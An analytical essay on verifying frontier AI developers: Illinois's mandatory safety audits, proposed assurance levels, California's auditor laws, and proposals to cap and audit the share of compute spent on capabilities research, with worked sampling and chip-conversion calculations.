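| Subject | What the Act says | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | the auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety | how much experience, and who judges it |
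| Independence | neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result | whether a tiny shareholding or a consulting contract counts |
| Method | "generally accepted auditing standards" and best practices | which standards those are for AI safety |
| Access | all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents | who settles a dispute, and whether "materials" includes the models or interviews with staff |
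| Timing | the developer hires an auditor every year and publishes the report within 30 days of receiving it | when the auditor must finish, and what period the audit covers |

A developer could hire its first auditor in December 2028 and receive the report late in 2029 without missing any stated deadline. It could also dismiss an auditor whose draft was unfavourable and hire another. The 30-day period starts only when it receives a report, and the Act does not require the developer to disclose that an earlier auditor left.

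The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any "material deviations" and recommend improvements. The Act defines neither phrase, so one auditor might ignore a three-day delay like Anthropic's in 2024, while another might call it material if staff had started using a stronger model in the meantime.

The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, meaning the arrangements that make people follow the rules, such as software that blocks a release until someone records a test result. It must describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

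The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. If officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it on the same grounds, so they may see no more than the public does. Another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, so the Attorney General could probably demand it in a lawsuit.

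### Conduct, truth and sufficiency

An auditor could check whether a company did what its framework says, whether its public statements are true, and whether its safeguards are good enough. A company can pass the first two checks and fail the third. Suppose its framework requires it to test, before each release, whether the model can help with cyberattacks. The company runs the test every time and reports the scores correctly, but the test is too weak to detect a dangerous model.

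| Question | Does Illinois require an answer? |
|---|---|
| Did the company follow its framework? | Yes. The Act orders large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and the audit covers that order. |
| Are its statements true? | Partly. The audit covers the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and the framework, but the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. |
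| Are its safeguards sufficient? | No. The framework must describe how the company assesses and reduces risk, but the Act sets no minimum. |

The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, and an auditor can report if any is missing. One is how the company reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before it deploys a model or uses it extensively internally. The auditor therefore checks that the review took place as described, and can accept the company's conclusion without repeating the analysis. The outside reviews Anthropic already commissions have the same limit.

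Checking a company against its own framework makes the audit more repeatable, because two auditors can compare a dated test record with a written promise more easily than they can agree on how much risk is acceptable. It also favors companies that promise less. A company that runs 19 of 20 promised tests has to explain a deviation, even though it ran more tests than a company that promised five and completed them all. Because a company can revise its framework during the year, the auditor also has to know which version applied on each date.

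### Four levels of assurance

Illinois does not specify how confident the auditor must be in its conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for stating that confidence. The levels do not rate the company's safeguards, so an auditor could find with high assurance that they are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
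|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, written statements from the company | dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | at least several months; partial access to the models' internals, samples of logs, records of decisions and computing use, interviews across the company | negligence; selective reporting of good results | problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
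| AAL-3, high | several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | continuous; tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, surprise inspections by several independent teams | deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | entirely new methods of evasion |

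Only AAL-1 was achievable when the paper came out, and assessors had already carried out early pilots. The paper projected that AAL-2 would be ready by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. It gave early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4 as possible but uncertain dates, which also depended on investment. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Some of its many contributors work at METR and Apollo Research, which already test models, so they have a professional interest in the growth of auditing.

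The paper estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for companies with revenue above $500 million, so cost is a weak reason to stop at AAL-1. But a three-week review and a nine-month investigation could both conclude that a developer "substantially complied", so a developer that wants only that finding has no reason to pay for the longer one.

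### "All models were tested before internal use"

A company making this claim might give its auditor a list of 40 models that its staff used during the year. Before looking for evidence, the auditor has to decide what counts as a model and as "internal use". Developers keep many versions of a model, including intermediate copies saved during training and variants for particular customers. Internal use could begin when one engineer tries a model or only when a whole department relies on it. The auditor also needs a complete list to confirm the claim, because a single untested model would make it false.

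At AAL-1, the auditor would read the company's statement and test reports, interview a few staff and run some tests on one model. The auditor could spot a problem if a report was dated after the model's internal launch. If the dates looked right, the auditor would largely have to trust both the dates and the list.

At AAL-2, the auditor would take a sample of models, compare each one's test logs with records of when staff first used it, and rerun some of the tests. If two of the 40 models were never tested, a random sample of ten would miss both 56% of the time, since (30 × 29) / (40 × 39) = 0.56. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to check 31 models, and might as well check all 40. Checking all 40 would still miss any model that the company had left off the list.

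At AAL-3, the auditor would compile a separate list of models from the company's computing records and continuous monitoring, then look for a test record for each one. The auditor would notice a large training run with no test record, but might miss a small modification of an existing model. The auditor would still assume the records were genuine.

An AAL-4 audit would drop that assumption. The auditors would need logs that nobody could alter unnoticed, evidence from the chips about what they had run, and surprise inspections. They might also reward employees who reported hidden computing. This would be excessive for an ordinary compliance audit, but the paper's intended uses include verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

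An Illinois auditor could reach AAL-2 for this claim if "materials" includes logs and access records, as it probably should. The Act does not provide for the continuous monitoring that AAL-3 needs. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends annual or semi-annual reviews only for slow-changing matters such as governance. Illinois's yearly schedule suits its purpose better than that warning suggests, because whether a company tested a model last March does not change afterwards. A yearly report is much less useful for judging whether the current system is safe.

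### California's two laws

California passed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026, and neither requires a developer to have an audit. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the statute, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". To qualify, an auditor must show expertise in assessing AI risks and propose its own benchmarks and methods. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the system as voluntary. Developers have some incentive to use it, because an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI.

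These organisations could come closer than an Illinois auditor to judging whether safeguards are sufficient, but two of them could use different benchmarks and disagree. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, would have had a new state commission publish both minimum compliance standards and "advanced safety standards" for systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum. Auditors could have used the advanced standards as common criteria for sufficiency, but the enacted law contains neither set.

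The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law without joining a public register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text, which is more precise about independence than Illinois's:

- An auditor may not assess its own earlier work for the client.
- Nobody may work on the audit who had significant responsibility for its subject as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.
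- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while working on the audit. An earlier draft extended this ban for 12 months after the audit.

The auditor must also report what it could not assess and any important gaps in its access, and must keep its supporting documents for ten years. The report goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Illinois would benefit from copying the rule on gaps, because readers could then see how much a favourable conclusion left out.

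### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works inside a company all year could see decisions as people make them, which an annual auditor cannot. But being embedded does not guarantee access to every model or the right to publish. Those terms would determine whether the arrangement resembles AAL-3 or a long AAL-1. As of early December, neither company seems to have published the terms or any findings by embedded evaluators.

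On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". No company seems to have released an audit under it yet.

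The accord is unlikely to replace Illinois's audit. Illinois will let a developer comply with designated federal rules instead of the state Act only if those rules include incident reporting and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. Those audits would also have to cover incident reporting, which Illinois's own audit does not cover.

### Payment, expertise, criteria and secrecy

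Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The ban on fees that depend on the result prevents the most obvious abuse, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and a body that audits the auditors. For AAL-3, it would require someone other than the audited company to pay. Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering the Act. Legislators could add the audit fee to that charge and let the state choose the auditor, which would remove most of the conflict of interest.

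Few organisations have both auditing experience and experts in frontier models, and many of those experts have worked for the developers. Illinois lets auditors contract specialists, so an accounting firm could lead an audit and hire a testing group for the technical work. The small number of large developers also limits how many audits the state needs. But Ziosi and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that California would need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". A shortage of auditors would affect Illinois first, because its audits are compulsory.

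Business groups have also objected that auditors lack agreed criteria. Citizen Portal, which summarises legislative hearings, reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of AB 1405 "premature" for this reason and warned that a register without clear standards would breed distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, told the same panel that businesses would not work without audited financial statements. The comparison is only partly apt, because financial auditors apply detailed accounting rules that AI safety lacks. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Bennett's objection is convincing when auditors must judge sufficiency, but much weaker for Illinois's main question, because the developer's own framework supplies the criteria.

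Confidentiality may cause more trouble in practice. Illinois lets a developer require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them from taking notes or from copying or keeping documents. Each restriction can be reasonable for model weights or security plans, but together they could leave an auditor with no evidence to support a disputed finding and nothing for a second auditor to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests monitored devices and secure rooms instead, and says that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. It also describes software that lets an evaluator examine a model without either side revealing confidential information to the other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested this software, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

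Existing assessments offer limited evidence of how well a compulsory audit would work, because developers have agreed to them and often set the terms. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer covered by the Illinois Act can't veto publication in that way, but it makes the redactions itself, and the Act gives the auditor no right to object to them.

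## A proposed limit on research compute, measured in chip-hours

An auditor could check a limit on computing power as well as a promise about testing, if the limit specifies what to count. OpenAI's best-known promise about compute did not specify this. When the company set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

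"Secured" could mean the chips OpenAI was already running, or it could include chips it had only ordered. "Over the next four years" could mean a fifth of those chips for the whole period, or a fifth of one year's computing spread over four years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives OpenAI's capacity as 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If the 2023 figure stands in for what OpenAI had secured, the pledge could mean any of these:

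| Reading | Power for the team | Share of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of one year's computing, spread over four years | 0.01 GW | 0.5% |
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, for four years | 0.04 GW | 2% |
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has at the time, ignoring "to date" | 0.38 GW | 20% |

In May 2024 Fortune, citing about six people familiar with the team, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Even so, a complete record of chip use would not have proved a breach in 2024, because OpenAI had not promised any particular amount for the first year.

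### Logging every job

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more precise limit. It would cap the share of a company's compute that goes into making its models more capable, and move the rest to customers and safety research. To verify the share, they propose these steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For a research job, it also records the code, the data and any other jobs or AI agents the job started. When customers or staff use a model, it records whether the output feeds into training.
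2. It converts the hours on different chips to a common unit.
3. People and software sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company also estimates how long chips stood idle.
4. The company publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.
5. An outside auditor verifies the figures.

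Their example shows a company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers where the output feeds into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities work includes the customer traffic that feeds into training, so its total falls from 66% to 20%.

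In the version on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, Larsen and Dean consider a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent a disaster and want governments to use the year to prepare a more durable policy. They published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

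To address the risk that a company lies, the proposal would have it include the disclosure first in its safety framework under California's SB 53, and later in its financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. Dean and Larsen expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures themselves.

### Adding up different chips

A new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one. The usual way to account for this is to convert each chip to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's rated speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. By this method, Amazon's Trainium2 counts as 0.66 of an H100 (1,299 / 1,979) and Nvidia's GB200 as 2.53.

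Other ratios are defensible. The GB200 can also work with 4-bit numbers, at twice its 8-bit speed, while the H100 has no 4-bit mode. A company that compared each chip at its fastest would count a GB200 as about 5.05 H100s. Total processing performance, the unit used in export controls, would cancel this gain because it multiplies speed by bit length.

Suppose a company uses 1 million GB200-hours for capabilities work and 15 million H100-hours for everything else:

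| Value of one GB200-hour, in H100-hours | Calculation | Reported capabilities share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no conversion) | 1 / 16 | 6% |
| 2.53 (8-bit speed) | 2.53 / 17.53 | 14% |
| 5.05 (fastest mode) | 5.05 / 20.05 | 25% |

The company meets a 15% cap under the first two methods and breaks it under the third. It would also break the cap if the ratio were 2.65, only 5% above Epoch's figure. If it did its research on the H100s and served customers with the GB200s, a higher ratio would lower research's share of compute instead. Publishing the ratios, as Dean and Larsen suggest, would let outsiders redo the calculation, but a legal cap would need a single official table of ratios that applies to every company.

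Even with an official table, chip-hours measure the capacity a company set aside for a job, not the operations its chips performed. A research team that raised its chips from 20% to 40% of their rated speed would perform twice as many operations under the same cap.

### A share of a growing total

A percentage cap allows more research as the company buys more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. If OpenAI had used 66% for capabilities in 2024, as in the example, that would have been about 253,000 H100-equivalents. A 15% cap at the end of 2025 would have allowed 261,000. The company could have complied without reducing its capabilities compute, although it would have given up a large increase.

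The June 2026 essay *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* instead recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for research. An absolute cap would not rise as the company bought more compute, but it would restrict a large company more than a small one, and a regulator would have to revise the number as research methods became more efficient.

The limit also has to specify whose chips count toward the total. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI estimates that this takes compute equal to up to roughly 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. If a developer used 18.75% of its own compute for capabilities research, counting a partner's chips equal to 25% of its fleet would lower that share to 15% without any change in the research.

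### Why "capabilities research" is hard to define

Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capabilities, even if the same work also improves safety. Their main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally to help with any of these. They admit that the category is hard to define precisely and that many cases are borderline.

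Their definition of capabilities work includes anything with "any" positive effect, but non-capabilities research may have "minimal" effects, so a project with a small effect seems to fit both categories. If a safety team builds a tool that detects when a model is reasoning badly, engineers could use it to monitor a released model or to find faults in the next one's training. Researchers can also use a test for dangerous abilities to learn which version of a model is stronger. Two auditors could agree about all the code in these projects and still classify them differently, because the effect depends on what the company later does with the results.

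Dean and Larsen reply that the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't use its non-capabilities compute to gain much capability. This is a sensible aim, but an auditor would have to estimate how much capability each project added, which is harder than assigning the project to a category.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in the summer of 2026, avoids some of the problem. It suggests that a company use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes, with limited exceptions. An auditor would mostly check that the company had published the work. A company could still do capabilities research with the safety compute, but it would pay for the work and share the benefits with its competitors. But researchers might avoid using the company's best methods in safety experiments,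 to keep those methods secret. The proposal therefore suggests starting the safety minimum at about 5% and raising it if the arrangement works.

### Thirty random projects and a 6% error

Each disclosure would describe a random sample of the projects the company counted as non-capabilities work. Dean and Larsen suggest sampling 30 projects in proportion to compute, so a project that used ten times as many chip-hours would be ten times as likely to appear. It would be safer if the auditor drew the sample rather than the company.

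| Share of this compute that is really capabilities work | Chance that at least one of 30 projects reveals it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 26% |
| 2% | 45% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 10% | 96% |

If all 30 sampled projects were genuine, up to 9.5% of the compute labelled as non-capabilities research could still be mislabelled, at 95% confidence. This category takes 11% of all compute in the "after" example, so the possible error is about one percentage point of the total. A year of fortnightly samples would cover 780 projects and reduce the 9.5% to about 0.4%, if the company behaved the same way throughout.

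These figures assume that a reader can recognise a mislabelled project from its description. If readers recognised only half of the mislabelled projects, a true rate of 10% would be as hard to detect as 5% is in the table. The sample would also miss capabilities work that the company had recorded under another heading, such as customer service, or had run on computers outside the log. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors look first at the jobs using the most compute and check whether they are capabilities research. That would complement the random sample, because a few very large jobs could matter more than hundreds of small ones.

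Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, since companies would be under heavy pressure to evade it. They argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. They base this estimate on an analysis of possible evasion, not a trial. No company seems to have run the full system, so nobody has compared its results with a known true split. A company could test the system by having one team add jobs of known type to the log and counting how many the classifiers and auditors got wrong.

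A law would also have to define the 6%. If it meant six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. If it meant 6% of the reported share, the true figure would be at most 15.9%.

### Checking the company's total

An auditor can compare the log with outside estimates of the company's compute. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 in two ways. It worked out which Nvidia chips would use the electrical power OpenAI had disclosed, and it separately divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by the price of a chip-hour.

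| Method | H100-equivalents, end of 2024 | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical power | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Cloud spending | 506,000 | 1.64 million | 1.14 to 2.41 million |

The 2025 estimates are 6% apart, but their intervals are much wider, so a log that left out a tenth of OpenAI's chips would still look plausible. The 2024 estimates differ by about a third. The evidence for Anthropic is less consistent. In a memo, OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of its own, while Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Differences in chips and prices could explain this, but an auditor would need the contracts to find out.

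Other checks look at the chips or the people using them. Ansari rates how ready the technical ones are:

| Check | What it can establish | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records | how many chip-hours a customer bought | yes, but each provider sees only its own sales |
| Software that classifies workloads | whether a cluster is training AI | yes, where the operator cooperates |
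| Power meters | roughly how much computing a site does | yes, but they can't identify the type of work |
| Counters in current chips | how many operations a chip performed | yes, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering |
| Secure meters built into chips | the same, with protection against tampering | only as designs |

Workload classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. That figure comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against a company that disguises its work. Distinguishing AI training from other computing, such as climate simulation, is also much easier than distinguishing capabilities research from safety research.

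Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, the meters would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A cap that started in 2027 would therefore depend on logs, billing records and people. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with whistleblowers, legal protection for them and harsh penalties might be enough to verify how much compute goes to customers, though it would prefer auditors with extensive access inside the company. Whistleblowers are well suited to exposing a large false report, because many employees would notice if the company used half its chips for something other than what it had declared.

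### Undeclared chips and international limits

An international agreement also has to deal with undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for such agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include satellite surveillance and five protect whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the proposals pay more attention to monitoring known sites than to finding hidden ones, although finding hidden sites is the first task to become unworkable as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

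Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Sales records can help but are incomplete. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

The proposed limits on training differ by a factor of a thousand. A 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, give 10^25 as an example of an initial ceiling. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, also from 2025, suggests 10^27. A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed on 16-bit numbers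 would reach these limits at very different times:

| Limit | Time to reach it with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 3 days |
| 10^25 operations | 29 days |
| 10^27 operations | 8 years |

A site small enough to avoid detection by satellite could therefore break either of the two lower limits within a month, but would struggle to break the highest. A lower limit covers more of the dangerous training runs but is much harder to enforce against someone who hides chips.

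Al Ramiah and colleagues also mention a speed limit of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. A cluster at that limit, running at 40% of its rated speed, would perform 10^25 operations in less than three days. The speed limit would identify sites that need monitoring but would not replace a limit on total compute.

The proposal would let an expert panel revise the limit using broad capability tests. If a model matched earlier performance with less compute, the panel could lower the limit. This would help the limit keep up with gains in efficiency, but with each reduction, a smaller hidden site could exceed it. A cap on American companies would be less vulnerable to this problem because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from large cloud companies, whose billing records a regulator could demand.

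### A rule based on a model's age

Under another measurable option in the AI Futures Project's summer proposal, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. An auditor can check a date more easily than a share of compute, and the rule needs no conversion between chips. But a company that kept updating a model would need to know whether each update restarted the nine months, and the auditor would still have to decide which uses counted as AI research.

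The same proposal describes a limit on risk as the ideal. For example, each company might have to keep the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1% per month. Outside assessors would estimate the risk, and a regulator would average their estimates. This limit has a number and a unit, but nobody could check an estimate of 1% against experience. The AI Futures Project accepts that such judgements would be more open to pressure and political abuse than a compute cap.

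### Objections to slowing development this way

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises an earlier AI Futures Project plan for an American–Chinese pause, during which both countries would build up huge amounts of compute. If the agreement collapsed, that compute would make the later acceleration faster. Dean and Larsen's plan has a similar problem, because companies under a 15% cap could keep buying chips to serve customers. A company that then returned to 66% would more than quadruple its compute for capabilities work almost immediately. Dean and Larsen partly accept the point, since they treat the cap as a way to gain one year.

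Another objection is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. It concludes that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each further gain in capability requires multiplying the compute used, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses proportionally less ground. For the same reason, a cap would slow progress proportionally less than it reduces compute.

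Companies that agreed on a cap among themselves could also face antitrust claims. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such an agreement as competitors restricting output. A cap set by a government should carry less of this risk.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether slowing development would do more good than harm. They would shift resources only after automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk, and they want preparations that have little downside if it never does. Publishing an audited split without a cap nearly meets that condition. It would also show how well the measurement worked before any company faced a penalty based on it.

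### California's proposed cap

California may require disclosure before it imposes a cap. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations on 18 November 2026 that include a power to cap "recursive self-improvement". Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* says companies would report every quarter how they divide their compute, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

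A cap on compute for AI systems doing AI research is narrower than Dean and Larsen's category of capabilities work. Their category would include a huge training run that people designed and managed, but the cap might not. Drafters would have to decide how much human direction takes a project outside the cap. Wiblin warns that companies could relabel their work if the law defines AI research badly.

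A 15% cap on average use over a 13-week quarter would let a company devote 65% of its compute to the restricted work for three weeks, provided it devoted none in the other ten. Fortnightly reports would expose this, and applying the cap to each fortnight would prevent it.

The recommendations are not law, and the cap may be dropped. Wiblin notes that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, did not mention the cap when he welcomed the report, though he named standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, a year after the start date in Larsen and Dean's estimate, unless legislators passed it as an urgent measure or in a special session.
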